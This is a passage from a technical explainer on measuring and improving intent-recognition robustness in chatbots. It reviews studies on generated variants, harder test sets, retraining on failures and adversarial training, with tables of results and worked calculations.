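| CheckWeather | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FindFlight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AirlineBot recognised every informal CheckTime request, but more than half of the informal variants it labelled CheckTime had a different intent. Guichard and colleagues attribute the low precision of BookFlight, ChangeFlight and CheckTime to cancellations that AirlineBot mislabelled as these intents. CancelFlight has perfect precision on the informal variants, but its F1 score is 0.41, compared with 0.84 on the held-out set.

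Precision on variants depends on how many variants each intent has. Cancellations made up 80 of the 300 variants in the two sets but only 10 of the 60 held-out utterances. With fewer cancellations to misclassify, AirlineBot would have had higher precision for BookFlight and CheckTime without recognising intents any better. Recall doesn't depend on these proportions because it uses only the utterances of one intent.

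Guichard and colleagues also calculated the robustness score on variants of held-out utterances. For CancelFlight it was 0.72 with generic synonyms and 0.36 with informal ones, so the weakness was not limited to the training sentences. For FindFlight it was 1.00 with both, but from only seven seeds, because the score excludes the three held-out requests that AirlineBot had missed.

For three other intents, the held-out seeds exposed failures that the training seeds had not. With informal synonyms, BookFlight scored 0.78, ChangeFlight 0.75 and CheckWeather 0.89, although all three had a recall of 1.00 on informal variants of the training utterances. With generic synonyms, CheckWeather scored 0.84, also compared with a recall of 1.00. Guichard and colleagues recommend held-out seeds for this reason. They found the same weaknesses as with the training seeds, plus new ones caused by writing errors.

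### LAUG's results before retraining

Liu and colleagues used LAUG on a larger scale, testing five models on two collections of task dialogues, Frames and MultiWOZ 2.3. Frames has 1,095 training dialogues and 137 test dialogues, while MultiWOZ has 8,438 and 1,000. BERT, ToD-BERT (BERT trained further on task dialogues) and MILU (a recurrent network) are classifiers. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and CopyNet generate the label as text. MILU and CopyNet were not pretrained.

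These are the F1 scores on MultiWOZ, in per cent, before any training on variants. Each is an average of five runs.

| Model | Original test set | Word perturbation | Paraphrasing | Speech recognition | Disfluency | Mean of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 93.40 | 90.96 | 88.51 | 82.35 | 85.98 | 86.95 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 91.27 | 88.95 | 81.16 | 87.18 | 87.14 |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 85.35 | 88.23 | 80.74 | 84.33 | 84.66 |
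| MILU | 91.33 | 88.26 | 87.20 | 77.98 | 83.67 | 84.28 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 85.25 | 87.40 | 71.06 | 77.66 | 80.34 |

All five models did worse on every kind of variant, and simulated speech recognition lowered scores the most. MILU and CopyNet were less than half a point apart on the original test set, so a developer could reasonably treat them as equals, but the gap was almost four points on the variants. The drops on Frames were similar, between 6.0 and 7.7 points, although the original scores there were lower (78.82 for BERT).

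This F1 covers the whole dialogue act, including the slots, so it doesn't measure intent recognition alone. Suppose a passenger gives a destination, an arrival time and a departure city, and each counts as one item. A model that gets the intent right but omits the arrival time has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

Some of the drops probably have little to do with intents. BERT lost 7.42 points on disfluent utterances, but only 2.35 when Liu and colleagues left out repairs such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". LAUG makes repairs only to slot values, so about two-thirds of that drop came from repairs that don't change the intent. The speech recogniser also altered slot values far more often than other words.

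Liu and colleagues then checked whether people caused the same difficulties. They took 120 combinations of one to three dialogue acts from the MultiWOZ test set and asked users to express each one aloud in two ways. The users recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever background noise there was. DeepSpeech2 transcribed the 240 utterances, and people checked the labels.

BERT's F1 on these utterances was 65.22 and MILU's was 63.55. BERT lost 28 points on real speech, compared with about 6 on the generated variants. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to LAUG testing one difficulty at a time, whereas a real utterance may combine several. For example, an unusual request can also be badly transcribed.

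The causes of the errors also differed. In LAUG's tests, simulated speech recognition lowered BERT's score by 11 points and paraphrasing lowered it by 5. Liu and colleagues sorted BERT's errors on real speech and found that varied wording contributed to 44% of them, features of speech to 29% and noise to 25%, with some errors having several causes. Neither BERT nor MILU produced any label for the ordinary question "How much should I pay for the train ticket?" LAUG's paraphraser had learned from MultiWOZ dialogues, so its wording may have been closer to the training data than the study participants' wording was.

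The 240 utterances were not live traffic either, since the users had been told what to ask for. The models date from the early years of pretrained language models or before, and DeepSpeech2 is older still, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The results show that generated variants can underestimate the difficulty of real speech, but not how much a current system's performance would drop on the same utterances.

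### Why failures from a search don't show how often users meet errors

Generated tests can also make a recogniser look far worse than its users find it. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, tested a recurrent network on requests about alarms and the weather. It got the intent and all the slots right for 87.1% of the original test set, but for an average of 29.2% on their test set of paraphrases.

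They had built that test set to be hard. They generated paraphrases by back-translation and with a network that adds noise to a sentence's internal representation, then sampled only from those that changed the predicted intent. Two people labelled each paraphrase, a third resolved disagreements, and they removed any that were meaningless or ambiguous. Sampling this way saved a lot of labelling, because most paraphrases cause no error, but it also means that the 29.2% figure applies only to the paraphrases most likely to fail.

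Selecting only the paraphrases that change the predicted intent can greatly lower measured accuracy. In an invented set of 1,000 paraphrases, the recogniser gets 900 right. The predicted intent changes for 80 of the 1,000, and the new intent is correct for 24 of those 80. Accuracy is therefore 90% on the full set but 30% on the selected paraphrases. A guided search also lowers measured accuracy because it concentrates on the candidates that seem closest to failing.

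Even a random set of variants doesn't give the rate at which users meet errors, because a generator chooses words in different proportions from people. The rate for users depends on how common each wording is:

error rate for users = sum of (share of requests with a wording × error rate for that wording)

With invented figures for cancellations, the calculation might look like this:

| Wording | Share of cancellations | Error rate | Contribution |
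| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cancel" | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| "call off", "drop" | 8% | 25% | 2.0% |
| "scrap", "axe", "nix" | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| All | 100% | | 5.4% |

If a generator produced equal numbers of variants for the three rows, the failure rate would be about 36%. A search that concentrated on slang could raise it to 80% or more. All these rates are correct, but only the 5.4% rate measures how often the system fails for passengers.

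A tester rarely knows how often users choose each wording, but doesn't need to with a random sample of real requests, because wordings appear in it roughly in proportion to their use. If the recogniser gets 27 of 500 randomly chosen cancellations wrong, the estimated error rate is 5.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.4%. A tester can't calculate a similar interval for users from a guided search, because the search doesn't choose requests at random.

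Manning's *Improving weak understanding for traditional AI*, a chapter from a guide for chatbot developers, recommends building the test set from production logs, so that each intent is as common in the test as in real use. For a pilot without logs, it accepts k-fold cross-validation, in which the developer divides the labelled data into parts and tests on each part after training on the others, but it warns that the results will be more optimistic than those from a test set built from logs.

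Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, labelled 6,492 real utterances from the logs of a deployed system with 42 intents. A small classifier answers first, and a language model reconsiders the utterances the classifier is uncertain about. The best version had an F1 of 0.857 on this data, which is more informative about that system than any score on a public dataset.

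The sample of 500 cancellations would include only about ten with "scrap", "axe" or "nix", too few to measure the error rate for each verb. Test-case generation can supply hundreds of variants with these verbs.

Before release, developers have no real requests to sample, and Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues (2022), in *High-quality Conversational Systems*, consider it impossible to predict how people will phrase their requests or how common each will be. They also warn that the distribution of requests keeps changing after release. For example, quarantine became a less common topic in a COVID-19 chatbot once vaccines were available. A sample from the first months would have been a poor guide to the following year, so developers need to keep drawing new samples.

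### Harder test sets written by people

Some intent benchmarks are difficult without any generated variants. The test messages in *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) are the first messages that users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days, and they contain slang, acronyms, and spelling and grammar mistakes. Domain experts wrote the training utterances to imitate users.

Arora and colleagues tested a BERT classifier and four chatbot platforms, including one from their own company, Haptik. The accuracy in this table is for messages that express one of the chatbot's intents:

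| Chatbot | Intents | Training utterances | Best accuracy | Agreement between annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mattress shop | 21 | 328 | 73.5% (BERT) | 75.8% |
| Fitness supplements | 28 | 600 | 84.0% (RASA) | 80.0% |
| Online gaming | 59 | 471 | 66.5% (Haptik) | 73.4% |

Systems of the time scored above 90% on datasets written by crowd workers. Scores were lower on this data partly because recognisers had learned to rely on individual words. For example, all four platforms classified "20 % discount available on emi" as a question about EMI (payment in monthly instalments) when it was about offers. The labels are also less certain. Annotators disagreed on a fifth to a quarter of the messages before experts settled the conflicts, partly because some intents overlapped. A score near 100% is therefore probably out of reach on this data.

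Arora and colleagues also repeated the tests after removing training utterances that meant nearly the same as others. The test messages stayed the same, but the recogniser had fewer wordings to learn from. BERT's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.1% for the mattress shop but only from 83.6% to 82.3% for the supplements. They report the larger fall as 22.3% of the original score, which is 16.4 percentage points. Comparing drops between papers therefore requires checking which of the two measures each paper uses.

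It takes less work to create a hard test by selecting part of an existing one. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020) did this with three public datasets in *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*. For each intent, they kept the five test utterances whose wording was least similar to that of the training utterances, giving distinctive words more weight in the comparison. This left 750 difficult test utterances for CLINC150, which has 150 everyday intents. They still trained the recognisers on the full training sets.

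| Recogniser | CLINC150, full test | CLINC150, difficult | BANKING77, full test | BANKING77, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 97.1% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 83.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97.0% | 88.4% | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Watson Assistant (enhanced) | 95.7% | 86.0% | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 94.7% | 81.6% | 89.9% | 74.5% |
| RASA | 89.4% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 76.9% |

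RASA and the Universal Sentence Encoder tie on the full test set of BANKING77, a collection of banking questions, but not on the difficult test set. On CLINC150, the gap between them grows from 5 points on the full set to 13 on the difficult one. How much a model's score drops on the difficult set also depends on the dataset. RoBERTa-base loses less than 4 points on HWU64, a set of commands for a household robot.

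Qi and colleagues worked at IBM, which sells Watson Assistant, so their favourable remarks about it deserve some caution. But anyone with a labelled test set can repeat their selection method. Since people wrote the utterances, the tester doesn't have to check whether a program has ruined them. However, the results, like those of a guided search, don't estimate accuracy for users.

### Repeats with newer models

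Newer systems still make many errors on HINT3. In 2025, Zaera and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of their two-stage system, which used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Among messages that matched an intent, it correctly classified 83.0% in the supplement dataset, 75.9% in the mattress dataset and 55.7% in the gaming dataset. The 2020 systems scored higher on two of the three, but Arora and colleagues had set them to reject almost nothing. Zaera and colleagues' system also had to reject messages that matched no intent, and it wrongly rejected some that did.

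In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, giving them a list of intents but no examples. On the gaming messages, the best model reached 53.7%. On SNIPS, which has seven intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%, and Ganesh and colleagues recommend giving that dataset less weight. The tested models are small, and many are several years old, so the results don't show how well the largest current models can perform.

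They also ran a robustness test on 500 requests from MASSIVE. Converting the text to lower case had no effect on any of the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, and removing punctuation had almost none. Swapping adjacent words cost 2.2 points on average. Typing errors did much more damage to some models than to others:

| Model | Accuracy on original text | Drop with typing errors | Accuracy with typing errors |
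| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typing errors because its score drops the least. But the last column, which follows from the other two, shows that the models' final scores are almost equal. The one-point difference is five requests out of 500, and the test used only one random set of errors. If most users type carefully, Qwen2-7B-Instruct is the better choice despite its larger drop.

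Rodrigues and Vas compared how Claude Haiku 4.5 and a simple classifier based on weighted word counts handle speech. They turned 120 utterances from CLINC150 into synthetic speech, added white noise and transcribed it with Whisper, a newer speech recogniser than DeepSpeech2. When the noise was as loud as the voice, the word error rate averaged 28.9%.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, clean speech | Accuracy, loudest noise | Drop |
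| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3% | 92.5% | 5.8 points |
| Word-count classifier | 92.5% | 80.0% | 12.5 points |

Claude lost 7 utterances and the classifier lost 15, a plausible difference but from a small sample. Rodrigues and Vas didn't report results under noise for RoBERTa, a stronger competitor. On ordinary test sets, a fine-tuned RoBERTa beat Claude by 95.9% to 84.1% on ATIS, partly because of that dataset's unusual combined labels, and the two were nearly equal on CLINC150 (89.1% and 88.5%). Accuracy on clean text doesn't settle which recogniser a voice assistant should use, so a developer would have to run both on noisy speech.

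### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Utterances to score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does the chatbot misunderstand its users? | One minus accuracy | A recent random sample of real requests |
| How many of the people who want to cancel does it recognise? | Recall for CancelFlight | A sample with enough cancellations |
| When it starts a cancellation, how often did the user want one? | Precision for CancelFlight | A sample with intents in their real proportions |
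| How well does it handle an intent if both kinds of error matter? | F1 for that intent | The same sample as for precision |
| Does it still understand a request after rewording? | Robustness score, with accuracy on the seeds | Valid variants of seeds it got right |
| How much accuracy does a particular kind of noise cost? | Drop | Seeds and their variants with that noise |
| Which of two recognisers copes better with altered text? | Accuracy on variants | The same valid variants for both |
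| How well does it handle wording unlike its training data? | Accuracy on a difficult subset | The test utterances least similar to the training data |
| Which words or phrases does it get wrong? | Valid failures, grouped by cause | Variants from a guided search, plus some random ones |

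## Retraining on the utterances that failed

Suppose a tester finds that AirlineBot mistakes "I need to axe my flight to Cambridge" for a booking request. The obvious repair is to add the sentence to the training data, labelled CancelFlight, and retrain the recogniser. The new version will almost certainly classify that sentence correctly, but it may not have learned that "axe" can mean "cancel", and it may have become worse at recognising other requests. The developer can check for these problems only by testing with utterances that weren't used in the repair, and has to plan this test before anyone generates variants.

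### From a confirmed failure to a new version

1. Divide the labelled utterances into training seeds and test seeds. Keep a separate set of natural utterances that nobody alters.
2. Generate variants from the training seeds, run the recogniser on them, and have people confirm that each apparent failure is valid.
3. Group the failures by cause, such as an unfamiliar verb, an unusual sentence structure or a typing error.
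4. Correct any wrong labels, including those of the seeds.
5. Mix the new utterances with the original training data. Training on the failures alone could make the recogniser forget requests it used to understand.
6. Retrain with the same settings as before, so that the data is the only thing that has changed.
7. Test the old and new versions on fresh variants of the test seeds and on the natural utterances.

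Grouping the failed utterances can reveal that the recogniser was right and the training data was mislabelled. *BotSIM* (Wang, Joty and colleagues, 2022) describes a Salesforce toolkit that lists misclassified paraphrases under the seed they came from, with the most troublesome seeds first. One seed was "Can you give me the status of my order". The chatbot assigned all 16 of its paraphrases to the intent for checking an order, which is plainly the right one, but the seed was labelled with a different intent. The toolkit suggests moving or deleting such a seed. A developer who retrained on the paraphrases without checking the seed's label would have added 16 mislabelled sentences to the training data.

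Test cases can have wrong labels too. Oracle's *Intent Training and Testing*, a guide for chatbot developers, warns that a large number of failed tests may indicate poor training data or utterances paired with the wrong expected intent.

Many teams also keep a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that they rerun after every change. *Building a Legal Dialogue System* (2021) describes rerunning one whenever the developers modify or retrain the model. From one batch of 238 utterances, they added the 78 that the system already recognised. A suite built this way can reveal losses but not gains, because the old version passes every case. Utterances that failed before a repair also belong in the suite, so that developers can check that they still pass.

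A few changed results in a regression run may reflect only small shifts in confidence. On Oracle's platform, a test case passes only if the recogniser's confidence in the right intent reaches a threshold, and the platform marks the case as unreliable if the confidence is within 5% of that threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a request that passed at 0.72 may fail at 0.69 after retraining, even though the recogniser still ranks the right intent first.

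### Why a training utterance cannot serve as a test

Oracle recommends keeping a random 20% of each intent's utterances out of training and using them for testing. Once "I need to axe my flight to Cambridge" is in the training data, a correct answer shows only that the recogniser has fitted that example. If a developer trains on all 36 confirmed failures and then reruns them, a score of 36 out of 36 is almost no evidence that the recogniser will understand the next passenger's request.

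The same guide advises developers with a low test score to retrain with utterances that reflect the test cases. This will certainly raise the score and may well improve the chatbot. But because the developer has chosen the training data to suit the test, the test no longer measures how the chatbot handles wording the developer did not anticipate. The test therefore needs new cases after each round of such retraining.

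Variants of the same seed are often nearly identical, so splitting them at random can put close copies of the test utterances in the training data. Suppose a developer generates ten variants from each seed, pools them and sets aside a random 20% for testing. For each test variant, the chance that the other nine from its seed are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The recogniser might train on "I need to axe my flight to Cambridge" and be tested on "I have to axe my flight to Cambridge". The developer can avoid this by splitting the seeds first and generating variants from each group separately. Wang and colleagues did so with a Salesforce template chatbot, using 150 training utterances for each of six intents and the remaining 145 to 222 for evaluation.

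Even if the training and test utterances come from different seeds, they will share vocabulary if the same thesaurus supplies their synonyms. "Nix" will then turn up in both training ("please nix my booking") and the test ("i want to nix my flight"). A good result shows that the recogniser has learned to handle "nix" in new sentences, which is useful, but not that it handles slang better in general. To test that, the developer can hold out some of the verbs, such as by training on "axe" and "scrub" and testing on "nix", or use a different generator for the test. Natural utterances are better still, because their wording doesn't come from a generator.

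### Adding only the failures

The least resource-intensive approach is to add only the variants that the recogniser got wrong to the training data. Wang and colleagues used two pretrained language models to generate 10,356 paraphrases of their training utterances, and added 528 that the chatbot had misclassified. The table gives F1 on the human-written evaluation utterances and on paraphrases of them.

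| Intent | Utterances added to the original 150 | Human-written, before | Human-written, after | Paraphrases, before | Paraphrases, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to agent | 105 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| End chat | 34 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Connect with sales | 62 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Check issue status | 118 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Check order status | 65 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
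| Report an issue | 144 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The human-written columns matter most, because the same models generated the paraphrases used for training and testing. The gains there are modest, and for every intent the 95% confidence intervals before and after retraining overlap. That doesn't rule out a real improvement, since both versions were tested on the same utterances, and five of the six scores rose while none fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harder intents improved more because they received more new utterances. "Report an issue" fits this explanation, but "Transfer to agent" received 105 new utterances and its score didn't change.

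Le and colleagues also added only failed utterances to the training data, using the generator they had trained on a voice assistant's errors. On German requests to the assistant, the original recogniser got only 15% of the generated test variants right, because they were selected to fool it. Retraining raised this accuracy by 70% and lowered accuracy on the standard test set by about 1%. The paper describes these changes as relative, but its other numbers fit percentage points better, which would mean the retrained recogniser got about 85% of the variants right. On the public MASSIVE dataset, retraining raised accuracy on the variants by 25% and again lowered accuracy on the standard test set by about 1%.

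The same generator produced the training and test variants, so these gains are probably close to the best case. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they had not established how closely the variants resemble what customers say, and they planned to test the retrained model on general data.

Adding only the failures without checking them introduces a higher proportion of wrong labels than adding the whole batch unchecked, because invalid variants are more common among the failures. But there are far fewer failures to read, so people can realistically check them all.

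### Adding all the variants

A developer can also add every variant, including those that the recogniser already gets right. This trains it to assign the whole family of variants to the same intent, and it doesn't require a test run first. Guichard and colleagues did this with AirlineBot, comparing three sets of training data: the original 10 utterances per intent, the same 10 with 15 more real utterances from their survey, and the same 10 with all the synonym variants that people had approved.

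To measure robustness, they used variants of held-out utterances. For informal wording, the scores were:

| Intent | Training utterances with variants | Original data | With 15 more real utterances | With variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookFlight | 50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| CancelFlight | 90 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| ChangeFlight | 72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CheckTime | 38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
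| CheckWeather | 73 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| FindFlight | 37 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The rise from 0.36 to 0.95 for CancelFlight is the most striking improvement in the study. But the comparison with real utterances is uneven, because CancelFlight had 80 variants and only 15 real utterances. The training and test variants also came from the same generator, which would have offered "nix", "scrub" and "axe" for both, so AirlineBot had already learned the verbs in the test. The improvement is real if passengers use those verbs, but 15 survey responses could hardly have included them all.

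Retraining on variants made with generic synonyms raised robustness from 0.72 to 0.91 for CancelFlight and from 0.76 to 0.96 for ChangeFlight, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.79 for BookFlight.

Guichard and colleagues then tested all three versions on survey utterances that none of them had trained on:

| Intent | Recall, original | Recall, more real | Recall, variants | Precision, original | Precision, more real | Precision, variants |
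| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookFlight | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| CancelFlight | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ChangeFlight | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| CheckTime | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| CheckWeather | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FindFlight | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

With the variants, recall fell for three intents and rose for none, and precision fell for five of the six. With more real utterances, recall rose for four intents and fell for none. Guichard and colleagues conclude that the variants caused no major loss overall, and that they complement real data but don't replace it. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first seems generous for CheckTime.

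Uneven training data may explain the losses. Each intent originally had a sixth of the data. After the variants were added, CancelFlight had a quarter of it (90 of 360 utterances), while CheckTime and FindFlight, which had the largest falls in recall, had about a tenth each. A recogniser trained on many more cancellations than questions about times may label uncertain cases as CancelFlight, and CancelFlight's precision did drop from 0.90 to 0.78. If the imbalance is the cause, a developer can avoid it by capping the number of variants per intent or giving each variant less weight.

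The test set is too small for the results to be conclusive. CheckTime's three recall figures are consistent with 10, 11 and 8 correct answers out of 12, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.67 could be a difference of two utterances.

### Retraining on LAUG's variants

Liu and colleagues had far more data. They first trained each of their five models on the original dialogues, then fine-tuned it on a set that also included LAUG's variants. There were as many variants as original utterances, in equal shares of the four kinds. These are the F1 scores on MultiWOZ, in per cent:

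| Model | Original test set, before | Original test set, after | Mean on variants, before | Mean on variants, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 93.40 | 93.32 | 86.95 | 91.06 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 93.29 | 87.14 | 91.26 |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 91.59 | 84.66 | 89.32 |
| MILU | 91.33 | 91.39 | 84.28 | 88.64 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 90.49 | 80.34 | 88.56 |

All five models improved on the variants by more than four points, and none lost more than half a point on the original test set. CopyNet, the weakest model, gained the most. It had been almost four points behind MILU on the variants, and retraining nearly closed the gap.

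On Frames, the smaller dataset, the two models without pretraining also improved on the original test set, MILU from 74.15 to 75.78 and CopyNet from 67.84 to 69.35. BERT fell from 78.82 to 78.21. Variants seem to make up for a shortage of ordinary training data only in models with little pretraining, and most current recognisers are extensively pretrained.

Liu and colleagues also tested different numbers of variants, from one for every ten original utterances to four for each original. BERT stopped improving at one variant for every two originals, while GPT-2 kept improving throughout. A developer with a BERT-style classifier could therefore have done without half the variants.

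The most useful check was on 240 utterances that people had spoken, because no generator had written them. Retraining raised BERT's F1 on these from 65.22 to 69.12 and MILU's from 63.55 to 66.77. Even after retraining, BERT scored 24 points lower on real speech than on the original test set, a gap much larger than the gains.

The researchers sorted BERT's errors on this speech by cause. Judging from their percentages, BERT made about 48 errors before retraining and 44 after. Errors involving features of speech fell from 14 to 11, and those involving noise fell from 12 to 10. The largest group, errors involving the varied ways people word a request, only fell from 21 to 20, so the generated paraphrases barely helped with these.

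### How far a repair carries over to other kinds of change

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on some kinds of variant makes a recogniser more robust to others by leaving one kind out of the training data at a time. In the table below, "other three" means that the training data contained every kind of variant except the one in the test. The figures are again F1 on MultiWOZ.

| Kind of variant in the test | MILU, no variants | MILU, other three | MILU, all four | BERT, no variants | BERT, other three | BERT, all four |
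| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word perturbation | 88.26 | 88.42 | 90.01 | 90.96 | 90.94 | 92.23 |
| Paraphrasing | 87.20 | 87.81 | 88.04 | 88.51 | 88.62 | 89.45 |
| Speech recognition | 77.98 | 77.90 | 86.97 | 82.35 | 83.48 | 89.86 |
| Disfluency | 83.67 | 83.96 | 89.54 | 85.98 | 85.22 | 92.71 |

Training on three kinds of variant barely improved scores on the fourth. Without speech errors in its training data, MILU scored 77.90 on speech errors, no better than with no variants at all. Including them raised the score by nine points. BERT gained 7.5 points on speech errors when trained on all four kinds, but only about one of those points came from the other three kinds. On disfluent utterances, training on the other three kinds slightly lowered BERT's score.

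This makes sense given what each kind of variant contains. Training a recogniser on "lester" for "leicester" may help it with misheard names, but not with "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". The large gains for speech errors and disfluency may also be partly due to their regularity. LAUG builds every repair from a wrong value, a correction phrase and the right value, so a model can learn the pattern. Paraphrases follow no such pattern, and training on them raised BERT's score by less than a point. These scores include slots, so the nine-point gain is not necessarily a gain in intent recognition.

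Retraining on one generator's utterances helps more with utterances from generators that make similar changes. Einolghozati and colleagues translated their training utterances into Spanish or Czech and back, kept the five best results for each, and labelled them with the seed's intent. They tested the retrained network on paraphrases from four sources. The scores are the percentage of utterances for which the network got the intent and every slot right.

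| Source of the test paraphrases | No added data | With Spanish back-translations | With Czech back-translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish, same translation system | 21.4 | 41.5 | 32.0 |
| Czech, same translation system | 34.2 | 41.4 | 50.7 |
| Czech, another translation system | 28.4 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| Network with added noise | 32.8 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Original test set | 87.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

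When the training and test paraphrases were translated through the same language by the same system, retraining gained 20 points for Spanish and 16.5 for Czech. Using a different language for the training paraphrases roughly halved the gain. On paraphrases from the noisy network, which doesn't use translation, the gain was only four or five points. A developer who reports only the results for matching language and system will overstate the improvement severalfold.

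Even the smaller gains could partly reflect how the test was made. It contained only paraphrases that had changed the original network's answer, so almost any other network would do a little better on it. Combining five copies of the original network, trained from different starting points but without any new data, raised the score by two points on average, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

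Adding back-translations in both languages raised average accuracy on the hard paraphrases from 29.2% to 40.3% and lowered accuracy on the original test set from 87.1% to 86.4%. If users' requests were a mixture of the two kinds, the retrained network would be more accurate overall when more than about 6% of them resembled the hard paraphrases.

### Adversarial training

Le and colleagues use "adversarial training" for adding failed utterances to the training data. The term more often refers to a method that creates no utterances at all. During training, the program calculates how to shift the numbers that represent the words so that the recogniser's error grows as fast as possible, and then trains the recogniser to give the right intent anyway. The usual formula is the fast gradient sign method:

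shift = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how wrong the recogniser is, and ε is a small constant. Suppose the vector for "cancel" begins 0.20, −0.50, 0.10, the gradients for these numbers are 0.30, −0.10 and 0.04, and ε is 0.02. The shift uses only the signs of the gradients, so the new vector begins 0.22, −0.52, 0.12.

Pan, Hang and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, applied this to RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model. They added a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing an utterance and its shifted copy similarly and other utterances differently. The three parts combine as a weighted average:

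total loss = (1 − λ)/2 × (loss on originals + loss on shifted copies) + λ × contrastive loss

With λ at 0.2, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Pan and colleagues measured accuracy on three public intent datasets, including the difficult subsets that Qi and colleagues had selected from each test set:

| Dataset | Full test, standard training | Full test, adversarial training | Difficult test, standard training | Difficult test, adversarial training |
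| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 97.4% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| BANKING77 | 93.9% | 95.0% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| HWU64 | 92.4% | 93.8% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

These improvements are on utterances that people wrote, and few of the other studies report such improvements. On the difficult banking questions, the method removed more than a fifth of the errors. With half the training data, it averaged 94.5% on the full tests, against 94.6% for standard training on all the data. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, though. Tuning covered three learning rates for both methods, but the adversarial one also had 120 possible combinations of other settings.

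The method produces no variants for the developer to check, but it also can't teach the recogniser new words. The shifted vector for "cancel" is still very close to "cancel" and corresponds to no actual word, so a recogniser that hasn't learned that "nix" means "cancel" will probably keep misclassifying it. Le and colleagues saw this kind of difference on their German requests, where training with gradients, in a version without the contrastive loss, raised the score on generated variants by only 10%, compared with 70% for adding the failures themselves. On MASSIVE, training with gradients made no difference.

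Einolghozati and colleagues tried a method between the two, adversarial logit pairing. It uses real paraphrases and trains on labels, but also penalises the network for scoring a seed and its paraphrase differently. If the seed's scores for three intents are 3, 1 and 0 and the paraphrase's are 1, 2 and 0, the mean squared difference is (4 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.67, and training adds a small fraction of that to the loss.

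Adding pairing to back-translations in both languages raised average accuracy on the hard paraphrases from 40.3% to 41.3% but lowered accuracy on the original test set from 86.4% to 83.6%. By the same calculation as before, pairing would improve overall accuracy only if about three-quarters of all requests resembled the hard paraphrases, so using the back-translations alone was the better choice for almost any real system.

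*DialTest* likewise reports that retraining on its generated utterances made recurrent networks more accurate at detecting intents and filling slots, and it describes better robustness in its industrial case study. Improvement on one kind of change transfers little to others, so the value of such a gain depends on whether the test utterances came from the same transformations as the training data.

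### Wrong labels between close intents

A mislabelled variant produces a false alarm during testing, which wastes a few seconds of somebody's time. Retraining on that variant is more harmful because it trains the recogniser to make the same labelling mistake.

Scattered mistakes in the retraining data do limited harm. Einolghozati and colleagues added back-translations that included meaningless sentences, with slot labels predicted by the network itself, yet accuracy on the original test set hardly changed. They had limited the new data's influence by giving its loss a weight of 0.1, but when they weighted it equally with the original data, accuracy on their development set fell by less than a point.

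Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they don't average out in training, and they tend to occur between intents that are close in meaning. In the same dataset, "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" have different intents, but a translation system may treat them as paraphrases. If it often turns "pause" into "cancel", the training data will contain many requests to cancel an alarm that are labelled as requests to pause one.

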